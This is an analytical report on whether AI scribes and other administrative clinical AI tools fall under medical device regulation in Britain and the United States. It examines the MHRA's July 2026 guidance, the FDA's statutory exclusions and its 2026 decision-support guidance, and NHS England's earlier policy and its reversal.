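# AI scribes and administrative AI outside medical device rules: the regulatory gap, the evidence and the proposals

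## What AI documentation tools do and what makes software a medical device

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it, and uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) to draft the clinical note. British health bodies call it ambient voice technology, and Australian ones call it a digital scribe. AI scribes are the best-known example of administrative AI, the tools companies sell for the paperwork around care. Other such tools draft letters, discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages, suggest billing codes, or summarize a patient's existing chart.

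Most vendors sell these tools without meeting the requirements that apply to medical devices. In Britain and the United States, a product with an administrative purpose, whose output a clinician checks, generally falls outside the legal definition of a device. But clinicians who later treat the patient rely partly on the note, so doctors, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether the definition should cover these tools. The disagreement depends on how the software turns speech into a record and what device law requires of the products it covers.

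### From the consultation to the record

Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, studied a pilot of these tools in the National Health Service (NHS) in the English Midlands, interviewing 45 people and observing 16 hours of clinics. The routine was much the same everywhere. Clinicians greeted the patient, asked for consent and started recording on a desktop computer or a phone. They mostly stopped typing while they talked. After the patient left, they switched the scribe off and read the draft.

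*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes, in order, the steps between switching on an AI scribe and receiving a draft note. First, a microphone converts the sound in the room into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Some products keep the recording, and others process it as it arrives. Every later step uses only these numbers, so the software receives no information about a rash the doctor saw but did not describe, a shrug or an unspoken line of reasoning. Clinicians in the Midlands pilot learned to compensate by talking through what they were doing, "as if there was a ghost in the room", as one GP put it.

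Speech recognition software then matches patterns in the signal to probable words. More than one reading may fit the same sound, particularly when people talk fast, talk over each other or use specialist terms. The result depends on both the sound and which word sequences were common in the training data. A transcript is therefore a best guess at what people said, although its purpose is still to reproduce their words.

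The software also has to work out who was speaking. It groups stretches of speech that seem to come from one voice and labels each voice as clinician, patient or someone else. If it mislabels a voice, a doctor's question about chest pain can become a patient's report of chest pain, even when every word is transcribed correctly.

Then the language model writes the note, and the software is no longer copying. The model takes in the transcript and instructions about the note's format, and produces text piece by piece, each time predicting a likely continuation. Kuhn writes that information from the transcript is filtered, condensed, weighted and arranged. Suppose a patient spends eight minutes on a sore knee and mentions in passing that the stairs have been leaving them breathless. The model's output determines whether the breathlessness appears in the note, how prominently, and in whose words.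 Kuhn thinks "summary" is a poor word for the result, which draws on the transcript, the formatting instructions and statistical patterns in the training text.

Scribes use templates and prompts, written by people, that fix which headings a note has and what goes under them. Some of the selection of what to record therefore happens before any patient arrives. In the Midlands pilot, clinicians kept wanting to adjust the prompts, but the NHS organisation refused because it had not approved the content that the altered prompts would put into letters.

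The clinician then reads, edits and signs off the draft, which from that point counts as the clinician's own record. The edits in the Midlands were often substantial. Clinicians cut irrelevant detail, reorganised the text and added missing information, including drug doses, relevant history, and items that nobody says aloud in a consultation, such as prescription numbers and reimbursement codes.

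An integrated scribe writes the accepted note directly into the patient's electronic health record, while with a stand-alone scribe the clinician copies and pastes it. Staff then use the note to prepare referral letters and billing codes. Some products also use it to draft entries for the problem list (the running list of a patient's conditions) or the medication list, for the clinician to confirm. Any audio that is kept sits outside the clinical record, so the next clinician normally has only the text, which may be long. One GP in the pilot said it took five minutes to read what had happened at the last consultation, compared with 20 seconds for the brief notes the GP was used to.

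### The other administrative tools

Tools that draft letters and discharge summaries work like the last stages of an AI scribe, but with more material. They may start from a transcript, an accepted note or the patient's record, and they fit the relevant information into a template. The reader is usually the patient or a clinician who was not present, such as a specialist or the GP who takes over after a hospital stay.

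Coding tools propose standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which in the United States help determine what an insurer pays. The simplest tools match a condition that someone named during the consultation to its code. More ambitious tools infer a code from findings when nobody named a condition, which is closer to making a diagnosis.

Chart summarisers condense the existing record for a nurse taking over a shift or a team receiving a transferred patient. A doctor can check a scribe's draft against their memory of the consultation they have just had, but someone reading a chart summary usually wants it because they have not read the chart, and can only check the summary by reading it.

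Reply tools draft answers to messages that patients send through an online portal. The clinician's check is the last step before the answer reaches the patient.

Single products often combine several of these functions, and users go further than the vendors' descriptions. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) asked GPs who used scribes what they did with them. Of the 216 who answered, 28% mentioned letters, referrals or messages, and 9% mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as interpreting symptoms, suggesting alternative diagnoses or cross-checking a treatment plan. When a vendor builds help with clinical decisions into a note-taking product, the product becomes more likely to count as a medical device, a process known as feature drift.

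### How widely clinicians use them

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a national survey of 2,203 hospitals, conducted from April to October 2025. About 77% used generative AI, which produces new text, up from 32% a year earlier. AI scribes were the most common use of AI of any kind, at 73%. Hospitals often got their other AI tools from the company that supplied their record system. For example, among those drafting portal messages with AI, 77% relied on that company alone.

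A hospital counts as a user even if few of its doctors have the tool, so surveys of individual physicians give lower numbers. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its headline figure of more than 80% using AI includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The share who used at least one tool was 72%.

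| Task | US hospitals, 2025, from Richwine and colleagues | US physicians, 2026 (2024 in brackets), from the American Medical Association |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes from a recorded consultation | 73% | no separate figure |
| Billing codes | 45% | 28% (21%), counted with charts and visit notes |
| Draft replies to patients | 42% | 19% (9%) |
| Discharge documents | 34% | 30% (20%), counted with care plans and progress notes |
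| Chart summaries | 33% for nursing handover, 26% for transfers of care | 28% (12%) |
| Requests for an insurer's prior authorisation | 30% | no separate figure |

In surveys between March 2025 and January 2026, Doximity, an American online network for doctors that sells AI scribes, found that the share of physicians using them rose from 20% to 29%. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 12 November that more than half of physicians in the company's latest survey used AI daily. That figure covers all uses of AI, including searches of the medical literature, not just scribes.

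Two surveys of British GPs give very different estimates of how many use AI scribes. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs used one, in 60% of their consultations on average, and respondents named 34 different products. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025 and found that 14% used one and another 39% intended to start soon. Nearly three quarters of Derksen's sample were under 45, compared with 57% of GPs in England, but weighting the answers only raised the estimate to 43%. Blease and colleagues recruited through an online doctors' network and warn that they may have reached too many digitally engaged GPs, which would make 14% too high if anything. Growth in use may explain part of the gap. Blease and colleagues also caution that their results describe patterns of adoption, not how common scribes are among all GPs,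 so the national share remains uncertain.

### What makes software a medical device

Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on its intended purpose. In Britain, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published in July by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies the general rule to scribes. Under that rule, a medical device is any instrument, software or other article intended for use on human beings for purposes that include the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease. *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a similar definition, which covers any instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Use in a hospital does not by itself make software a device in either country.

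The manufacturer largely determines a product's intended purpose. Under British law, it is judged from the labelling, the instructions for use and the promotional material, including websites and sales presentations. The MHRA gives the example of a scribe that only summarises the conversation, which is not a device but would become one if its maker advertised that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A general disclaimer, such as a line stating that the product is not for diagnosis, does not override medical claims that the company makes or implies elsewhere. The equivalent idea in American law is intended use, which the FDA's *Step 1* defines as "the objective intent of the persons legally responsible for labeling". The FDA assesses each function of a piece of software separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions.

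Britain sorts products that meet the definition into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" belongs in Class IIa or higher. The MHRA reads that phrase broadly, to include software that gives a diagnosis by itself, software that supplies decisive information for one, and software whose maker claims that it supports a clinician's diagnostic work. A program that used the consultation to calculate how likely the patient was to have a disease, and was intended for clinicians to rely on in choosing treatment, would be Class IIa. Most other software devices are Class I. An outside certifier must approve products in Class IIa and above, whereas most Class I makers declare their own compliance.

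The United States has three classes of medical device. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, explains that most AI devices so far have been Class II, for moderate risk. Their makers usually have to show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III devices need clinical evidence and the FDA's approval before sale. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, and none appeared to use generative AI. A scribe maker that did have to apply would find few close precedents.

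### The duties that device status brings

In the United States, devices of every class are subject to general controls, which require the company to register, list the product with the FDA, run a quality management system and report adverse events. A 2017 handbook from the legal educator PLI describes duties after sale that include reporting malfunctions as well as injuries, tracking devices, and carrying out postmarket surveillance, which means collecting and analysing safety data once the product is in use. A manufacturer that changes a device the FDA has reviewed must generally make a new submission, unless the FDA has already accepted a plan for that kind of change. British law imposes similar duties.

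The FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the definition, and the MHRA's device rules stop at the same kind of boundary. A company whose scribe or letter-drafting tool falls outside it still has to obey data protection law and keep to its contracts, and its NHS customers may set conditions of their own. Under device law, however, it does not have to:

- gather evidence before sale that its drafts are accurate and safe, or show such evidence to a regulator or certifier;
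- run a quality system to the device standard, with controls on how it designs and tests the software and corrects faults;
- register with the device regulator or list the product, so the regulator has no complete record of which scribes are on sale;
- report an injury or a malfunction, for instance a fault that drops allergies from notes;
- monitor how the product performs after release, or act on what the monitoring finds;
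- seek review before it changes the product, even if the change is a new language model underneath.

These missing duties are the regulatory gap. Classifying scribes as medical devices would not close it completely, because a device's requirements depend on its class. SC CTSI's *Class I Devices*, a university guide to the American rules, notes that many Class I products go straight to market with registration, listing and a modest set of quality and labelling requirements. The maker of a scribe in the lowest class would have to report harm and list the product with the regulator, but in most cases nobody outside the company would have to test the scribe's notes before doctors used them.

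## The view that a draft checked by a clinician is administrative work

The MHRA and the FDA both leave the ordinary AI scribe outside device law, for better reasons than the phrase "regulatory gap" might suggest. They regard writing up a consultation as paperwork, whether a person or software does it. In their view, a scribe that turns a conversation into a note adds no clinical judgement about the patient, and a clinician corrects the draft before anyone relies on it. They think device law should apply to software that makes or steers a medical decision. A British trade body and a former head of the FDA have defended much the same position, though the American version goes further than the British one.

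### The British guidance of July 2026

The MHRA published its guidance on 29 July 2026. It explains how the agency interprets the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 in England, Wales and Scotland, and does not change the law. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules.

The argument depends on the difference between software that is useful in a medical decision and software that has a medical purpose. A program that reproduces a medical text on screen may help a doctor reach a diagnosis, but its maker intends it only to reproduce the text. A program that summarises a meeting of clinical experts may produce notes that matter a great deal to a later decision, but its purpose is to document the meeting. The MHRA can therefore answer the objection that later clinicians act on the note. It accepts that the note may have clinical value, but holds that this does not make the software that wrote it a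 device.

The first five of the guidance's nine worked examples are not devices. Example 1 is a scribe that produces a transcript. Example 2 writes a summary, which the clinician corrects before saving it to the record. Example 3 sorts information from the consultation into structured entries for the problem list, the medication list or order sets (prepared groups of orders for tests and drugs), and may remind the clinician of data that seem to be missing. Example 4 is the simpler kind of coding tool, which only matches codes to spoken terms. Example 5 drafts a discharge summary or a letter, and may draw on the patient's existing record as well as the consultation.

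The MHRA gives nearly the same two reasons each time. One is that the maker does not intend the product to go beyond what the clinician and patient discussed or, if the software also uses the patient's record, to "derive or recommend any new information" that would affect a clinical decision. The other is that a clinician reviews the output, edits it and decides whether to accept it.

Examples 6 to 9 are devices. Example 6 is a scribe with an option for "generated insights", which adds suggested diagnoses, treatments or follow-up to the summary. Example 9 drafts a report from a clinician's dictation and the patient's test results, then suggests diagnoses with little or no explanation of its reasoning, so the clinician has to rely on the output. Both go beyond recording what people said. Example 8 is an AI agent, a program that acts by itself, which saves transcripts to the record without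 review, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them.

Example 8 differs from an ordinary scribe in two ways: nobody reviews its notes before they are filed, and it also involves judgements and test orders. The MHRA's reasoning concentrates on the judgements and test orders, and it gives no example of a scribe that only files unreviewed notes. This leaves open whether such a scribe would be a medical device. If documenting a conversation has no medical purpose, it is hard to see why skipping the review would create one. In that case the clinician's check, which appears in all five non-device examples, may matter less in law than its prominence suggests.

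### One scribe, two brochures

Example 7 is the oddest of the nine because the scribe becomes a device through its advertising, although the MHRA describes it as identical in function to the summarising scribe in example 2. The claim to guide diagnosis would probably put the advertised scribe in Class IIa, while the same program advertised without that claim has no device duties.

If the point of device law is to control the risk from a product, it looks perverse to regulate two identical scribes differently because their makers' claims differ, since both will drop the same allergy from the same note. But the rule has a reasonable defence, because a company's claims affect what people do with its product. A doctor who has heard that a scribe guides diagnosis has a reason to rely on it, and a hospital has a reason to buy it for that job. A regulator can also ask a company to prove a claim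 of medical benefit. The drawback is that a company can largely choose its own regulatory status by changing the claims on its website.

The choice is limited because a disclaimer does not cancel a medical claim. The maker of the scribe in example 6 states that its product offers no clinical suggestions, and the screen carries a warning that the insights feature does not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. The MHRA still treats the product as a device because the feature offers diagnoses and the sales material promotes it. The agency also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk and asks makers to try removing the hazard through design first.

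The MHRA treats hallucination more leniently. It calls hallucination a well-known behaviour of generative AI with a potentially broad impact on these products, but holds that unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new purpose. On that reading, a scribe that adds a diagnosis nobody mentioned has malfunctioned but has not become a device. The MHRA does expect makers to ensure that a system behaves consistently with its stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect from its design and presentation. It is doubtful that this has much force for an ordinary scribe, because the same guidance excludes products that are not devices and refers their users to NHS England's advice.

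The MHRA is more demanding about later changes. It notes that makers increasingly build scribes on flexible technology that lets them add complex uses quickly, and it tells them to reassess whether device law applies "with every change of their product". A scribe that starts as example 2 and later gains an insights button becomes example 6, and the maker must then comply or remove the feature. The maker does this assessment itself, and if it gets it wrong or skips it, there is no device registration that would alert the agency.

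On the day the guidance appeared, the heads of the MHRA and of NHS England's technology directorate wrote jointly to hospital trusts and regional health boards. Their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), states that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving anything the software generates before they rely on it for patient care. It also asks boards to make sure that staff know the output may contain inaccuracies, and to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The exemption therefore leaves this work to the hospital and the doctor, whereas device law would have put part of it on the manufacturer.

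### The trade body's argument

techUK, the trade body for Britain's technology companies, welcomed the decision in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement of 14 August. It argues that most scribes on the market help clinicians with documentation and "do not diagnose, treat, or make clinical decisions". It says that treating them as devices was a cautious, interim position, and that the MHRA was right to revise it as the evidence and the market matured. It also argues that regulation should be proportionate to risk, and that identical requirements for a scribe and an algorithm that reads scans would be neither proportionate nor coherent.

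The appeal to proportion is the strongest part of techUK's argument. Certification takes money and time, and patients gain little from it if a tool is clerical. The comparison with scan-reading algorithms is weaker, because British device law never required scribes to be treated the same way. A scribe that only summarised would normally have been in Class I, below diagnostic software, so the practical choice was between the light duties of Class I and none. techUK also does not say which evidence had matured, and its members include companies with an interest in the outcome. It does point out that NHS buyers who want device status can still make it a condition of purchase.

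### What American law leaves out

Congress reached a similar result by statute in 2016. The 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and that section excludes five kinds of software function from the term "device" (official text on govinfo). Two of them, software for a healthy lifestyle and software that moves or displays test results, have little to do with note-taking. The maker of a scribe can try to rely on the other three, which cover administrative support, electronic patient records and clinical decision support. Clinical decision support software gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations about diagnosis or treatment.

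The administrative exclusion covers software for the "administrative support of a health care facility", such as billing, appointment schedules, admissions and inventory. The FDA labels these functions "likely not a device" in *Step 2* of its online questionnaire for developers, and elsewhere on its site it gives software that determines billing codes as an example. Coding tools therefore fit the exclusion easily. Software that drafts clinical notes fits less well, because every item in the statute's list concerns running an institution rather than a particular patient's condition, although the word "including" means that Congress did not intend the list to be complete.

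The exclusion for electronic records looks closer to what a scribe does. It covers software that serves as a patient record, to the extent that it transfers, stores, displays or converts the format of the equivalent of a paper chart, under three conditions. Health professionals, or people they supervise, must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The records must be part of health technology certified under a federal programme. And the maker must not intend the software to interpret or analyse the records for diagnosis or treatment. FDA said in *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) that it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that lacks only the certification, which helps sellers of stand-alone scribes.

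That 2019 document also lists, among products that are not devices, an app that records a clinician's conversation with a patient and sends the recording to the patient. The app is a forerunner of the AI scribe, but it only stores and transmits the recording. A scribe's language model selects and rewords what was said, and Congress had no reason in 2016 to consider whether that counts as converting a format.

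A product with no medical purpose does not meet the basic definition of a device, so its maker may not need an exclusion. Most commentators treat the simplest tools this way. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, says that a tool that only transcribes clinical notes would likely fall outside the FDA's oversight, but that the agency could regulate diagnostic or treatment suggestions from the same software.

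Section 520(o)(2) bars the FDA from regulating an excluded function as a device just because the same product also has a device function. When the FDA reviews the device function, however, it may assess how the excluded function affects that function. If a scribe gained a diagnostic feature that worked from the draft note, for example, the FDA could examine whether errors in the note made the diagnoses less accurate, but it could not require the company to submit the note-writing function for review.

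### A scribe that suggests a diagnosis

Once a scribe offers a diagnosis, its maker can no longer rely on the exclusions for administration and records. The remaining exclusion is for decision support, and the software must meet all four of the statute's criteria to qualify. The table shows how they apply under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, which Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, transcribes in full in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

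| Criterion | How the FDA reads it | A scribe that suggests diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system | Such a system measures something in or about the body for a medical purpose. Software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of coughs or recited sentences is a device. | Passes if it uses only the words that people spoke. Fails if it analyses the sound of the patient's voice for signs of illness. |
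| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information | This includes symptoms, some test results, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines. | Probably passes, since symptoms and history make up most of a consultation. |
| 3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | A list of options passes. A single specific diagnosis or instruction fails. | Passes with a list of possible diagnoses. A single answer fails, though the FDA may choose not to enforce. |
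| 4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on it | The maker should explain the inputs, the method, the validation results and any missing data. Urgent decisions fail. | Depends on what the maker discloses and where clinicians use it. |

A scribe that listed several possible diagnoses in a routine clinic, and showed the basis for each, could therefore stay outside device law in the United States. In Britain the MHRA would treat suggesting diagnoses as a medical purpose, as it does in examples 6 and 9. The American position covers advice that a clinician can check, which goes well beyond paperwork.

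The guidance bears less directly on the plain scribe. The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, among the outputs that can satisfy the third criterion. Neither of its two illustrations condenses a consultation, although the category sounds like administrative AI. One is software that recommends assessments before a patient goes home, and the other is software that gathers possible care instructions for the discharge papers.

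Reply tools are close to another limit of the exclusion, which covers only software for health professionals. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. A clinician who edits each draft reply is arguably the user, but that argument would no longer hold if a clinic let the software send medical advice by itself.

### Gottlieb and software inside the record

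The January 2026 guidance replaced a much stricter version from September 2022. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) reported that the FDA had significantly narrowed the exemption compared with its 2019 draft and had excluded software for time-critical decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute and had held back useful products.

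The fullest criticism came from Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, Gottlieb (2025) argued that Congress meant to regulate software by its clinical use, but that the 2022 guidance had begun to regulate it by its analytical power. Under that guidance, a tool could count as a device because it combined scans, consultation reports and laboratory results, or because it was good enough that clinicians would tend to accept its conclusions. Including such a tool in an electronic record system might then make the whole system a device.

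Gottlieb thought companies would respond by leaving the tools out, as many record vendors had already limited their software to avoid review. In the past, they could connect separate, regulated modules for tasks such as image analysis, but that works badly for AI whose value lies in reading the whole record together. Gottlieb cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than the participating physicians, but giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their decisions, partly because it was in a separate window outside the record.

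Gottlieb's article proposes judging software by how it presents its analysis. Under this proposal, the FDA would not review a tool before sale if it adds to the information a clinician has and does not make autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions. An AI scribe is an easier case than the tools Gottlieb has in mind, since its makers claim only that it records. So anyone who accepts the argument for AI that synthesises a whole chart should accept it for AI that drafts a note.

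The fear that one AI feature could make an entire record system a device is hard to reconcile with section 520(o)(2), which bars the FDA from regulating the excluded functions of a mixed product. The new feature would face a real regulatory burden, but the excluded functions would not. Gottlieb also proposed that the FDA set criteria for these tools' design and validation, then use evidence from actual practice to verify that they improve decisions. The FDA imposes neither requirement on an AI scribe outside device law, so the article supports exempting scribes from review before sale better than it supports leaving them unchecked afterwards.

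Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He told Craven (2025), in *Gottlieb*, that the FDA should oversee all AI tools used in delivering care, with as few exemptions as possible, because so little is known about how AI interacts with medical decisions. On this view, companies should welcome the scrutiny, since doctors and patients would trust a product more if the FDA had reviewed reliable data on it.

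### What changed in January 2026

The FDA moved most of the way towards its critics' position. It issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). Two FDA staff, Faruq and Deoras, explained the changes to industry in March (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

The most important change is that the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the law's requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion) for software that gives a single recommendation, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails the third criterion, so it is legally a device. The agency also dropped its rule that software for time-critical decisions fails the third criterion, although urgency still counts under the fourth. The Congressional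 Research Service describes the recent approach as "somewhat deregulatory".

One of the FDA's new examples resembles an AI scribe. The software takes a radiologist's written findings about a scan and proposes a summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The radiologist reviews, revises and finalises it. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, a commentator named Lotter said that this product would have been regulated under the earlier guidance because it gives a specific diagnostic recommendation, even though it works only from text, not the image. Under the new policy, the FDA will not regulate it.

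Faruq and Deoras limit the example by noting that the FDA still focuses its oversight on software that analyses the image itself to produce the findings, and on software that bases its recommendation on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. Even with these limits, the example goes beyond what the MHRA allows. If the FDA leaves alone a summary that adds a diagnosis, because a doctor finalises it, the agency has little reason to object to a summary that adds nothing.

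A decision not to enforce is also less secure than an exclusion. Congress would have to amend section 520(o) to remove an exclusion outright, but the FDA can change an enforcement policy by issuing new guidance, as it did in 2022 and 2026. A company selling a summary with a built-in diagnosis therefore depends on the FDA continuing not to enforce.

The new guidance keeps the warning about automation bias that Gottlieb disliked. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. It expects the bias to be stronger in urgent decisions, when clinicians have little time to consider other information, and takes this into account under the fourth criterion.

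That is a sensible reason to treat emergencies differently, but it doesn't apply well to note-taking. A doctor finishing 20 notes at the end of a clinic faces no emergency, but may still overlook an omitted symptom because the draft reads well. The FDA asks whether a product's design and setting allow a professional to review a recommendation independently, not whether professionals actually do so. Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, expects the changes to allow wider use of generative AI in diagnosis. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he warns that this could increase automation bias and erode clinicians' own skills.

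### The power to reverse an exclusion

Section 520(o)(3) lets the FDA bring excluded software back under regulation. The agency must first find that using the software "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". It must then publish the finding with its reasons and evidence, propose an order, allow at least 30 days for public comment and issue a final order. In making the finding, it must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, how far the software supports clinical judgement, whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of its output, and who uses it and where.

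Under the statute's text on govinfo, the FDA's power to bring excluded software back under device rules covers records, test results and decision support, but not administrative support. A footnote in the FDA's 2019 guidance extends the power to administrative software, but the statute takes precedence. Administrative support is therefore the safest category for a scribe's maker to claim, even though its wording fits clinical notes least well. The FDA would then have to argue that the scribe was never administrative, or that it meets the criteria for Class III, the highest-risk class, which section 520(o) still allows the agency to regulate.

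The FDA does not appear to have used its power to reverse an exclusion. Its *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) lists the documents in which the agency had interpreted the five exclusions: four final guidance documents and one rule that brought its regulations into line with the Act. None was an order reversing an exclusion. This evidence is indirect and stops at December 2024.

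This silence does not show that the software has done no harm. The 2024 report found more benefits than risks, which gives the exclusions some support. But it covered every kind of excluded software, including fitness trackers, and used information from July 2022 to July 2024, before most of the growth in AI scribes. Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026), a law firm's note on the FDA's request for comments for its next report, points out that the agency conceded at the time that people may under-report harm from these products because the law does not require anyone to report it. The FDA needs evidence of likely serious harm to reverse an exclusion, but the exclusion removes the main duty that would have produced that evidence.

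### What the view depends on

The administrative view assumes that a summary adds nothing to what the clinician and patient said. The MHRA includes this in its examples as the maker's intention, but it is too strong as a description of what scribes produce. Hallucinations add content, and a note can mislead without adding anything, as when a patient's passing remark about breathlessness is left out of a note about a sore knee. The Royal College of Physicians goes further and regards summarising a consultation as a clinical judgement in itself. But doctors' own notes are also selective and contain mistakes, so defenders of the exemption need only show, by measurement, that corrected AI drafts are no worse than the notes doctors would otherwise have written.

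The view also assumes that clinicians actually review the drafts. This is more plausible for a scribe, because a GP can compare its draft with a conversation that ended two minutes ago. The discharge letter in example 5 may draw on weeks of entries by other people, and the doctor who signs it may not have read them all. The MHRA still puts both products in the same category for the same reason. NHS England accepts that review will sometimes fail, because it tells boards to plan for automation bias. Neither regulator makes the exemption depend on how often review fails, so studies of how many errors clinicians catch could undermine the argument without changing any product's legal status.

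Finally, the view holds only if a product's stated purpose is a fair guide to how people use it. Relying on stated purpose is practical, because a regulator can read a brochure more easily than it can watch thousands of consultations, and a company can know where it stands before it starts selling. But some of the GPs whom Derksen and colleagues surveyed already use their scribes for help with clinical decisions. The MHRA observes that generative AI may work outside its intended purpose, with or without prompting from the user, and holds that a user's misuse does not in itself change that purpose. Its reference to a reasonable user's expectations gives it some room to intervene when a maker has designed or presented a scribe in a way that invites such use. It has not indicated how common the use would have to become for it to do so.

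## The view that summarising a consultation is already a clinical judgement

For more than a year before the MHRA's July 2026 guidance, NHS England told hospitals and GP practices that a scribe which summarised a consultation was probably a medical device, and warned them not to use one without device status. When the MHRA and NHS England dropped that position, the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objected that summarising a consultation is not clerical work. The college's argument is the main alternative to the administrative view, and NHS England's 2025 policy gives some idea of how it would work in practice.

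### How a summary came to count as a device

The reasoning began with guidance on digital mental health products that the MHRA published in February 2025. Under its two-part test, software is a device if it has a medical purpose and "high functionality". Functionality is low if the software only stores information, passes it on unchanged, shows fixed content or does a calculation that the user can easily verify. Processing information with AI counts as high. The MHRA put "AI transcriber and consultation summarisers" in the high group because the summary goes into the patient's record to help with decisions about care, and the professional "may not have time to verify all summaries".

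The MHRA counted a result as "easily verifiable" only if the maker had user studies showing that a typical user reliably notices errors in realistic conditions, including time pressure. The agency devised this standard for calculations such as questionnaire scores, but scribes also raise the question of whether the person checking the output would notice a mistake.

On 27 April 2025, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applied the test to scribes. Under the guidance, a tool that only transcribes is probably not a device, because qualified users can easily verify a transcript. A tool that also summarises with generative AI has high functionality and is probably a device. A product could also be a device if it generates letters, codes or records that inform clinical decisions, or if anything makes its output harder to check.

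The argument was weakest on medical purpose. The MHRA's list rated only functionality, and it gave the same high rating to a chatbot that signs up new users, so a high rating did not by itself make a summariser a device. NHS England filled this gap by counting a product as a device if it "informs or drives medical decisions and care". This definition was very wide, because almost every clinical note informs a later decision. *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, concluded that any output except a verbatim transcript would make a scribe a device if clinicians later consulted it to decide on diagnosis or treatment.

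### What NHS England required of suppliers

On 9 June 2025, NHS England sent a priority notification ordering NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet its standards, according to *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* in HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers. *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), by Essex LMC, a committee that represents GPs, sets out the requirements. A tool that summarised medical information needed Class I status, and one that gave diagnoses, management plans, referrals or calculations needed at least Class IIa. Suppliers also had to name a clinical safety officer, pass an outside security test, connect to NHS systems and show evidence of benefit in the type of care they wanted to sell to.

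NHS England then built the device requirement into a national registry of suppliers. Its notice *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (October 2025) required applicants to hold Class I status. The registry listed 19 suppliers by January 2026, according to HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026). Suppliers certified themselves, and NHS England checked only that their submissions were complete and endorsed none of them. Class I status did not require outside testing either, so a hospital could buy a listed scribe whose summaries only its maker had checked.

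### The reversal

HSJ (2026) reported on 29 June that the MHRA was about to take most scribes out of device regulation. It called this the loss of "a key oversight mechanism" in a market that NHS leaders had compared to the Wild West, and said national leaders wanted a faster roll-out. The guidance followed a month later. On the same day, the MHRA rewrote the scribe entry in its *Digital mental health technology device characterisation regulatory qualification and classification*. The entry now covers only a scribe that suggests diagnoses, where the professional cannot review the reasoning. NHS England revised its own guidance to match, and York (2026), in *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026*, notes that the registry no longer requires a declaration of conformity from every supplier.

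Commentators disagree about whether the MHRA changed its position. York, who works for a compliance consultancy, thinks it significantly narrowed what counts as a device. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *AVT* (2026), calls the guidance a clarification of how the agency applies existing rules. The law has not changed, and the MHRA had never expressly said that a summary has a medical purpose. But it removed its published remark that professionals may lack the time to verify summaries. AI processing still counts as high functionality in the revised mental health guidance, so on that test a summarising scribe's status now depends entirely on its purpose, and the difficulty of checking its output no longer affects the result.

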